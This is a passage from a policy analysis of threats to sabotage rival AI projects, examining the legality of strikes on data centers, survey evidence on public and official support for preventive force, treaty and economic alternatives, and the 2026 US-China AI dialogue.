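American companies face the same risk. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A rival that would not bomb a data center in Virginia might attack one in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that the host governments would have legal authority over the sites and could use them as leverage in a dispute, while the United States might face pressure to defend them. Air defenses and underground construction may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

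Brookings also notes that location matters much less for training than for answering users' requests, because users notice delays. Companies that feared attacks abroad could therefore bring their training runs home and leave the other work where it was. Threats against foreign data centers might then push the most worrying projects into the United States and China, where nuclear weapons would protect them.

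### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of war applies to a strike on a data center even if the two countries were at peace beforehand. Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment began new armed conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain, and an American missile strike in Johor would start one with Malaysia.

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets the test for which objects an attacker may target. An object's nature, location, purpose or use must "make an effective contribution to military action", and destroying it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either part is civilian. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

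For a data center, the important words are "use", meaning what an army does with it now, and "purpose", meaning what the army will do with it later. A contract between the army and the owner is not enough to make the building a target, because the building has to serve the army. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a law scholar quoted by The Intercept (2026), considers a data center targetable if it is used "solely or primarily for military applications". Just Security's test is broader and can include a shared building in which an army processes intelligence, plans operations or runs military AI, though storing personnel records for park rangers would not count.

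Training a model fits this test poorly. A building is not a target now just because a company trained a military model there last year. Future use counts only if it is almost certain, which excludes a general-purpose model that an army might adopt one day. In peacetime, there is no military action for the model to contribute to. The case is different if a company is updating a targeting model for an army at war, because destroying the site could disrupt that army's operations.

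The United States interprets "military action" more broadly than most countries, to include things that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as the oil that Islamic State sold. The Washington Times describes an attack early in the war on a data center that processed banking transactions, which its sources called the main means of paying the Revolutionary Guard. The American interpretation would make that attack easier to justify, but also an enemy's attack on a cloud company whose taxes support the American military.

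*Bombing Clouds* (ICT4Peace, 2026) explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to check what a building is before attacking it, and must treat it as civilian if doubt remains. If Iran really attacked Amazon "to identify the role" of its data centers, it used the attack to find out what it should have checked first. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if no army was using the sites or was almost certain to use them, but that the public evidence is too thin for a final judgment. Opinio Juris says the strikes may also have been indiscriminate.

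A shared building can be a target too. If an army uses one of a building's ten server halls and the other nine hold civilian servers, the whole building becomes a military objective, and harm to the nine civilian halls matters only for proportionality. The American and Israeli view, described earlier, leaves that harm out of the proportionality assessment. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it, and would also expect the attacker to disable only the army's servers if it could, perhaps by a cyberattack.

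Both views count deaths among technicians and neighbors, as well as patients who would foreseeably die because a hospital lost its computers. Losing access to a bank account does not count unless it leads to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether lost data or a failed service is damage in its own right. Attackers have to consider only the harm they can foresee, and outsiders rarely know which tenants a data center has. A hospital might therefore be safer if the attacker knew it relied on the data center, but publishing the list of tenants would create other security problems.

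If the United States and China were at war, Malaysia would have duties as a neutral country, including not letting either side use its territory as a base. But a 1907 Hague convention on neutrality does not require a neutral country to stop belligerents from using its telegraph and telephone cables, even private ones, as long as it treats both sides alike. Nobody has settled whether renting out AI chips is closer to providing cables or to hosting a base.

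Governments must also take feasible steps to keep civilians away from military targets. South Korea built a separate data center for its defense ministry, and when North Korea attacked that center in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. Separation is less useful for general-purpose AI, because an army can copy a finished commercial model onto its own machines. Those machines may then be lawful targets, but bombing the building where the company trained the model would not remove the army's copy.

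## Do publics and officials support force against non-violent programs?

A government that decided a foreign data center was a lawful target would still have to answer to its own public for bombing it. In the earlier model, political trouble at home is part of *C*, the cost of striking. Suppose public disapproval would raise *C* from 5 to 7, and public approval would lower it to 3. The president would then order an unpopular strike only if *p* is above 14%, and a popular one only if *p* is above 6%. A rival that thinks *p* is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12.5% would see no chance of the unpopular strike and a 52% chance of the popular one.

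The numbers are invented, but rivals can read opinion polls and can more easily dismiss a threat that most voters oppose. The closest evidence on what voters would support comes from experiments about countries that are developing nuclear weapons but have not yet attacked anyone.

### Striking a country that is building a bomb

*Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) surveyed people in Britain and the United States about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and would soon have its first bomb. The country had refused to stop, and its motives were unclear. Some respondents read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. Roughly half of the Americans and a third of the Britons supported attacking the nuclear sites of an autocracy. Support for attacking a democracy with the same program was about 11 percentage points lower in the United States and 13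 points lower in Britain.

The main reasons seem to have been that people found a nuclear-armed democracy less threatening and thought it more wrong to attack one. What they expected to lose by attacking, and how likely they thought the attack was to succeed, explained little of the difference.

This would help an American president who threatened a Chinese project and hurt a Chinese leader who threatened an American one. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, a large survey experiment in China, found that the Chinese public is also more reluctant to use force against democracies. That is a problem for MAIM, which needs China's threats to be as believable as America's. Another experiment, in Brazil and China, found that United Nations approval affected support for force more than the target's regime type did. If the Security Council authorized its strikes, Yudkowsky's coalition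 might therefore win public support more easily than one rival acting alone.

Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019), in *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?*, tested more of the details that a president would have to weigh. In February 2019 they showed a representative sample of 3,000 Americans a fictional news article in which North Korea had resumed testing a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the continental United States, and Washington was considering a large preventive air strike. Six randomly assigned groups each read a different version. Respondents then said whether they preferred a strike, and whether they would approve if the president ordered one regardless of their preference.

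In every preventive version, most people preferred not to strike. When the article cut the chance of destroying North Korea's ability to retaliate from 90% to 50%, the share who preferred a conventional strike fell from 41% to 23%.

Other details mattered surprisingly little. When one version added a 10% chance that North Korea would kill 300,000 people in American cities (30,000 expected deaths), support rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because the extra danger made dealing with North Korea seem more urgent. About a third of respondents preferred a strike even when it was nuclear, and raising the number of North Korean deaths from 15,000 to 1.1 million did not significantly change overall support. Among opponents of the death penalty, however, preference for the nuclear strike fell from 26% to 7% as the death toll rose. Among supporters of the death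 penalty, it rose from 38% to 49%, a change that could be due to chance.

The sixth group read that North Korea had also attacked an American navy ship and killed 46 sailors. In that group, a narrow majority (52%) preferred to strike back. Without the attack on Americans, a substantial minority was still willing to strike.

In every version of the survey, more people would have approved of a strike than preferred one. The nuclear strike expected to kill 15,000 people was preferred by 33% and would have been approved by 50%. Approval is probably the better guide for a rival trying to predict an attack, because a president can order the strike first and face the public afterward. But that approval may not last, because some people expect too much of a strike. A third of those who read no estimate of the odds thought a conventional strike had at least a 75% chance of destroying all of North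 Korea's nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, has said that this is inconceivable, since nobody knows where all the weapons are. Voters might be just as optimistic about bombing a data center if they did not realize that a copy of the model could survive in another city.

### How the question changes the answer

The Japan Times (2019) reported that over a third of Americans "would back" a preventive attack on North Korea, which could mean either that they preferred a strike or that they would approve of one already ordered. 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) criticized both this kind of headline and the experiment itself. In the experiment's fictional article, military leaders warned that an attack would be less effective later, and the article didn't explain why North Korea would start a war that would destroy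 it. One respondent concluded that not striking meant a "100 percent chance of future attack".

This is a fair criticism, though it does not explain why support fell sharply when the strike was less likely to work. The criticism would apply more strongly to a survey about AI, because a question stating that a rival's superintelligence would rule the world would assume an answer to the main dispute.

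Ordinary polls are even harder to interpret. In 2017, when the United States and North Korea were exchanging threats, CNN, Gallup and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked Americans about using force and got quite different answers.

| Poll | What it asked about | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Military action if economic and diplomatic efforts fail | 58% |
| CNN | Military action in response to weapons that could reach the US mainland | 50% |
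| Chicago Council | Air strikes on nuclear production sites | 40% |
| Chicago Council | Sending troops to destroy nuclear sites | 28% |

Gallup told respondents that the alternatives had failed, which may be why its question drew the most support. None of the questions included an estimate of how many people would die. A government could cite the first row as evidence that its public supported it, and its critics could cite the last as evidence that the public did not.

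OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* also describes research in which support for a strike that would have killed many civilians dropped when people were asked about law or ethics, even if they did not know the law. Opponents of bombing a data center would certainly bring up the law, so a survey that left it out would probably overestimate support.

Party loyalty may matter more than any of this. The Chicago Council found that 54% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats supported the air strikes on North Korean nuclear sites. In the experiment by Haworth and colleagues, 44% of President Trump's supporters preferred the strike with only a 50% chance of success, compared with 8% of everyone else.

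The American strikes on Iran in June 2025 divided people in a similar way. Many Republicans had wanted the United States to stay out of Israel's war with Iran, but most approved of the strikes once Trump ordered them, while most Democrats disapproved. The polls before and after asked different questions, so they do not measure exactly how many people changed their minds. The strikes targeted a program that American leaders had described as a danger for decades, during a war Israel had already started. A president who wanted to bomb a data center would probably have to create most of that alarm, but could count on some loyal supporters to approve.

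### Do officials follow the public?

Public opinion can restrain a leader who pays attention to it. It can also affect a threat's credibility if foreign officials think the leader pays attention to it, even if the leader doesn't. Between October 2024 and January 2025, researchers tested both possibilities on 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy jobs, and on 103 members of the British Parliament.

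Each participant played a national security adviser. In one invented crisis, Iran had killed thousands of soldiers and civilians with chemical weapons, and participants said how likely they were to advise a nuclear rather than a conventional response. In another, Pakistan had used nuclear weapons on Indian troops, and participants judged how likely India's prime minister was to favor nuclear retaliation. A randomly varied fictional poll showed that about four in five citizens of the country considering a nuclear strike either supported or opposed it.

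| Participants | Likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran: public opposed / in favor | Thought India likely to favor a nuclear strike: public opposed / in favor |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% / 57% | 61% / 82% |
| UK government employees | 26% / 42% | 58% / 83% |
| UK members of Parliament | 19% / 35% | 64% / 77% |

The difference among members of Parliament in the Iran scenario narrowly missed statistical significance, probably because there were so few of them. The poll mattered less in a third crisis, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons against forces from the participant's country. Its effect there was statistically significant only among the British government employees. This may mean that officials listen to the public more when they are deciding whether to escalate first, as they would be if they considered bombing a data center in peacetime.

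Earlier experiments on conventional force produced effects of about the same size. Learning that the public was in favor raised support by 16 points among members of Israel's parliament considering strikes on Lebanon, by 19 points among British members of Parliament considering patrols in the South China Sea, and by 15 points among American officers considering operations in Somalia.

The answers about India are the most useful for deterrence, because they concern what officials believe about another country's threat. They are direct evidence that public support can raise *q*. But a real poll would probably have a smaller effect, since few real questions about war divide people four to one. Most of the participants were also ordinary government employees recruited online, and none of them were making a real decision. India is also a democracy, and officials in Washington might pay much less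 attention to polls in China, if they trusted them at all.

Public opinion also depends partly on what the leader does. If many people approve of a strike only because the president has ordered it, a president who expects this has less reason to heed unfavorable polls. The rival then has to guess how the public would feel after the bombing, which polls taken beforehand cannot measure.

### Officials imagining AGI

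The experiments with officials used scenarios in which someone had already used chemical or nuclear weapons. RAND's crisis exercises are closer to the case of a peaceful program. Girven, of RAND, reports 52 runs using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry as players. Each run lasts two hours, and the runs total more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out to about 13 people a run.

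In the six runs that Predd and colleagues described, participants who expected AGI to bring a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, even though nobody had attacked anyone. This is some evidence that fear of an outcome can push officials toward confrontation even when the other side has done nothing violent.

"More aggressive" need not mean military. Participants discussing how to speed up American AI often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data. They also considered steps that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable, and these need not involve force either. Girven says the exercises are meant to prepare officials for a crisis, not to predict what they would do. At about 13 people a run, six runs would involve only around 80 participants.

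CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* provides some evidence on the other side. In 2023, experienced national security professionals played randomized crisis games in which the rival's level of AI varied, and the variation had no observable effect on their strategy. However, a small number of games can easily miss an effect. The players were also thinking about AI as one military advantage among several, years before anyone had proposed MAIM, and were not facing a rival about to build something that nobody could resist. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that better AI in a rival's hands will automatically frighten officials into acting.

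### Opinion about AI itself

No large survey seems to have asked the public in any country whether it would support attacking a data center to stop an AI project. The available polls measure concern about AI, which does not imply support for war.

RAND asked 2,000 Americans how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% chose 6 or higher, and 38% chose 10. People who knew more about AI were no more worried than people who knew less. RAND concludes that the worry comes from a general sense of competition with China and has little to do with AI specifically. If so, an American president might win support for a strike by talking about China, without having to persuade many people that the computers were dangerous. But RAND did not ask about force, and most people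 who worry about a competitor do not want to attack it.

The only experiment that comes close to testing this question is very small. A researcher recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for LessWrong, a forum where many users have thought about AI risk for years. About half of them imagined being president of the United States when China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. In this scenario, China was hiding what it was doing and planned to give the AI control of many systems, including its military, within days or weeks. No better intelligence would arrive in time, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike with "all available capabilities". Of the participants who read this scenario, 38% authorized the strike.

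If 21 people read the scenario, 38% is eight people. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share in the larger group could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 59%. These readers were not a random sample of any public and were much more likely than most people to believe that a self-improving AI could be catastrophic.

The scenario also leaves out almost everything that makes the real decision hard, since it gives no estimate of Chinese retaliation or of how much a strike would achieve, and no alternative such as an ultimatum or a call to Beijing. The project was not clearly peaceful either, because China was about to put the AI in charge of weapons. Most of these readers still refused, which is perhaps as interesting as the 38%, but there were too few answers to support much of a conclusion either way.

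The experiment mainly tested whether reading about such a crisis would change people's expectations of cooperation between the two countries. Readers of the scenario put the chance of mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centers within the next century at 28%, compared with 23% in the other group. For a robust joint pause in AI development, the figures were 19% and 13%. Thinking about a strike may have made cooperation seem a little more likely, but this result also needs a much larger test.

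### The activity, the imagined weapon and the cost of war

People might oppose a strike on a peaceful program because they object to attacking someone who has done no harm, doubt that the program will produce a weapon, or fear the war that could follow. The nuclear experiments provide some evidence about each reason.

An attack clearly matters, since support for striking North Korea rose when it had killed American sailors. But a third or more of Americans would often support a strike without such an attack, so a program does not have to be violent to attract support for force. The weapon people imagine also seems to matter a great deal. Everyone in the two nuclear experiments knew the weapon was a nuclear bomb, and the fear it caused depended partly on who was building it. People have no equally familiar picture of an AI project, so one person may imagine a chatbot and another an unbeatable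 army.

The evidence on whether the risks of war reduce public support for force is mixed. Americans were much less willing to strike when the attack might fail, but they hardly reacted to a small chance of losing American cities or to a million foreign deaths. A public that thinks this way might accept a strike on China if leaders called it safe and certain to work. Mazarr points out that neither superpower could hit all of the other's AI sites without nuclear weapons, which would then be a political problem as well as a military one for the country making the threat.

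A good experiment would separate these reasons by describing the same data center to everyone and randomly varying the rest:

- what the computers are for
- whether their owner has attacked anyone
- how likely a strike is to work
- how likely it is to start a nuclear war

If support for force collapsed whenever the owner of the computers had attacked nobody, a government would have serious difficulty making a believable threat against peaceful computing. If support depended mostly on what people thought the AI could do, the government could make its threat more believable by convincing its own voters that they were in danger, whether or not they were.

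## What would make the response fit the provocation better?

Convincing voters that a foreign data center is dangerous might make bombing it more popular, but the bombing would still look disproportionate to the computing. Governments could reduce the disproportion by outlawing the computing first, threatening something milder, promising to spare a rival that complies, or giving up the threat of force.

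### Outlawing the computing first

Under a treaty, force would be a response to a broken promise rather than to computing alone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes the first article of one draft treaty. Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. It would also promise to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by other parties against development in countries outside the treaty. An attacker would then have less reason to fear that the other parties would defend its target.

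A ban would also make the evidence easier to interpret, because fewer large training runs would have an innocent explanation. If the share of suspect runs that are dangerous rose from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5, a run with a single warning sign would be 67% likely to be dangerous, instead of 30%. A ban could either reduce or increase the temptation to cheat. A country that no longer fears falling behind may care less about racing. If *B*, the value of continuing, fell from 3 to 1, a 10% chance of a strike would be enough to deter the country, instead of 30%. But a country that cheated while everyone else had stopped might win outright, which would raise *B*.

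MIRI's longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes its numerical limits as guesses and leaves many details for later negotiation, as the NPT left the details of inspections to each country and the IAEA. The harder problem is who would decide whether a country had broken the rules. The IAEA's board could vote 19 to 3 against Iran because Iran had few allies on it. If the United States and China led an AI treaty, each would mainly suspect the other of cheating, and neither would readily accept the other's verdict.

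Two disputes from the Cold War and its aftermath suggest that accusations of treaty violations don't lead to bombing when the accused has nuclear weapons. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defense did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied any violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that a 1987 treaty had banned. Russia denied it and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The Krasnoyarsk case shows that patient pressure can work, but it took six years, which is much longer than an AI training run.

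A treaty would not settle the legal question either, since breaking a treaty is not an armed attack. The members would still need the Security Council's approval or the violator's consent. They could try to write that consent into the treaty, as the African Union's founding treaty does by giving the union a right to intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. But lawyers disagree about whether consent given in advance remains valid once the government objects.

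Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think it would be more practical to regulate how armies use AI than to regulate AI itself. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI recognizable, perhaps by running it on distinct hardware or isolated networks. They cite rockets as a precedent. Long-range missiles and space launchers looked much alike in the early 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos while the launchers still stood above ground. Under such a standard, disguising a military system as a civilian one would be a much clearer provocation than training a model. However, a company could follow the standard and still build a superintelligence that nobody could control.

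*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt and high under mutual threats of sabotage. These ratings are the judgments of authors who favor a halt, but they also ask whether a standoff based on sabotage could turn into an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could. They argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt without a way to detect and stop cheating, and that threats would give them a reason to develop it. If they are right, states would have to make the threats before any treaty existed, while the mismatch between provocation and response was still at its worst.

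### Answering in kind

Economic measures resemble the provocation much more closely than missiles do, and they are not "force" under the UN Charter. The United States already uses them. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, is the most advanced one China may buy under license. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

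Such measures are easy to believe but may not hurt enough. In the earlier model, a target that values its project at 3 and is 90% sure of losing 2 units to sanctions expects to lose only 1.8, so it continues. A loss of 4 units would be enough to deter it, since 0.9 × 4 is 3.6. Whether chip controls hurt China that much is disputed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, which was "probably many years behind". In 2025, Vaynman and Volpe thought that export controls would not prevent rough parity between the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

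Denying chips also works slowly. It limits what a rival can build next year, but the chips the rival already has keep running, so it would do little about a training run due to finish next month. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, regardless of how China uses the chips. To make the restrictions a threat China could avoid, the United States would have to offer to lift them if China stopped the run Washington feared, but lifting them would give China the means to start again.

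China can also apply economic pressure. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to many companies' subsidiaries. Economic threats can therefore change a superpower's policy, at least when the change is small and easy to reverse. But a government that thought superintelligence would decide its future would probably accept a shortage of rare earths rather than stop developing it.

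A state could also respond by expanding its own computing. Matching a rival's project reduces the risk of a rival monopoly and threatens nobody directly. But it increases the other risk in MAIM's dilemma, loss of control. If each of two independent projects has a 1% chance of escaping its owner's control, the chance that at least one does is about 2%, and the race may raise both projects' chances.

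### Sparing a rival that complies

A milder threat can still fail if the target expects to suffer whatever it does. The political scientist Reid Pauly made this point in a 2024 article on what he calls the assurance dilemma, and Mueller cites the article in his chapter on averting attacks. A target gives way only if it believes that it will be punished if it defies the threat and spared if it complies. But steps that make the threat more believable can make the promise to spare the target less believable.

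The condition introduced for sabotage, (*q* − *r*) × *H* > *B*, shows how this can happen. Here *r* is the chance that a target is attacked even though it has complied. If *H* is 10 and *B* is 3, a *q* of 50% and an *r* of 10% are enough to stop the project, because the left side is 4. Rehearsing air strikes on data centers might then raise *q* to 70%. But if the rehearsals also convince the target that it is more likely to be attacked even if it complies, and *r* rises to 45%, the left side falls to 2.5 and the project continues.

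Libya is the usual warning against disarming. It gave up its weapons programs in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government said at the time that the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to invade. NATO was responding to Gaddafi's attacks on his own people, not to his old weapons programs, but a government deciding whether to disarm may not care about the difference.

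The country with the AI project can also reassure the country that might attack it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling". They say it could send costly signals, such as public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or take steps that made trampling very difficult or impossible.

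They identify two reasons why signals might fail. First, AI could make today's penalties trivial. If a government would lose 2 units of reputation by breaking a promise, and dominating the world is worth 100, an aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it had the AI, and then break the promise. Second, governments change. If each new administration has a 10% chance of being aggressive, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the next five will be.

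However, Patell and Guest point out that the rival does not need complete reassurance. It may doubt that AI can give anyone such dominance, that the United States will be the one to get it, and that the United States would use it to trample others. Suppose China puts the chances of these three things at 50%, 50% and 60%. Multiplied together, they give a 15% chance of being trampled, above the 10% at which a strike becomes worthwhile in the earlier example. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 7.5% and China would not strike. The promise also only has to last until China expects to catch up.

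Patell and Guest discuss measures such as writing protections for other countries' sovereignty into an AI model's specifications, using hardware to block certain AI capabilities, and changing who in government can use such systems and how. They admit that if a rival were certain the United States would gain decisive power alone, making restraint credible would take technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy work. A company's promise would probably not be enough. They cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The research found that Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Private ownership therefore may not make a project look peaceful from abroad.

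### Doing without the threat

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller considers how a state could prevent attacks on its AI projects and sorts its options into three strategies.

| Strategy | Typical measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Air defenses, concealment, hardened sites and spare capacity, or attacking the rival's weapons first | The state pays at once, and the attacker can pick whatever is still exposed |
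| Threaten and respond | Retaliation, public commitments, red lines | Small attacks may not seem worth a war, and a hidden attacker may expect to escape blame |
| Reassure and reward | Joint projects, transparency, leaving data centers exposed on purpose | Reputations change slowly, and either side can withdraw the rewards |

Mueller doubts that retaliating in kind, though it looks proportionate, would deter a state that was losing the race. Such a state might happily trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". If China expected a finished American project to do it 100 units of harm and valued its own trailing project at 3, it would gladly lose its project to destroy the American one. The United States would therefore have to threaten something China valued more than its data centers, and China might doubt that Washington would escalate that far. The defender would then face the mismatch problem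 too, though in a milder form because it would be answering an actual attack.

Mueller also mentions that a state could make its threats more credible by placing likely targets near civilians, since an attack would then be more likely to escalate. MAIM's proponents advise placing these targets away from civilians, which would protect civilians much better.

The strategies can also undermine one another. For example, a state cannot both protect its data centers perfectly and reassure a rival by leaving them exposed. Mueller prefers measures with few such conflicts, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify an attacker. He also advises the leader in the race not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military, though this advice may be awkward for American companies trying to attract investors.

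Frelinger and Mueller build on the protective strategy in AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough that attacks on it achieved little, and develop defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The aim is to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In the model, such defenses reduce *L*, the loss that a state fears from a rival's project. If *L* fell from 100 to 40, a strike on that project would be worthwhile only if the chance of the loss was above 25%, instead of 10%, so the country would have less need to threaten anyone.

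Mazarr proposes a broader version called Resilient Equilibrium, with four parts:

- formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress
- better intelligence on AI programs and on accidents and misuse
- enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind
- stronger defenses across society, from infrastructure to disaster recovery

He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM makes striking first the official policy. He concedes that leaders who believed in a sudden, decisive breakthrough might still attack.

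India and Pakistan offer a precedent for these commitments. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, despite several rounds of fighting. Neither side can be sure that the other's list is complete, but each gives up little by keeping the agreement. A similar agreement on data centers would be easier in one respect, since the largest sites are already on public maps.

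Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would have reason to sabotage a superintelligence project whatever their doctrines said. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing attacks on their technology. They say an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. In their view, giving up MAIM would leave the danger in place and remove the escalation ladders and inspections that make it more manageable.

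This is a serious objection to relying on promises, but a weaker one to resilience, because spare capacity protects a country even if its rival is lying. It also doesn't follow that governments should announce threats. Two countries that both expect sabotage can set up inspections and a hotline without either declaring a right to bomb the other. Resilience has its own risk, because a rival that sees data centers becoming harder to attack may decide to strike while it still can. MAIM's proponents warn against hardening for a similar reason. Resilience also wouldn't do much for anyone who fears losing control of AI, since protecting a project from attack doesn't make it less likely to go wrong.

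### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to try reassurance on a small scale. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to hold talks on AI safety at the Beijing summit in May 2026. The first dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

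According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

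Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the two had agreed a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation, AsiaOne reported. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

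The incident channel could help if a training run failed and its owner suspected sabotage, because the other government could at least deny it quickly. But the two governments have announced no limit on training, no inspections and no promise to leave each other's data centers alone. The agreement on military operations would not rule out an air strike on a data center, as long as a person ordered it.
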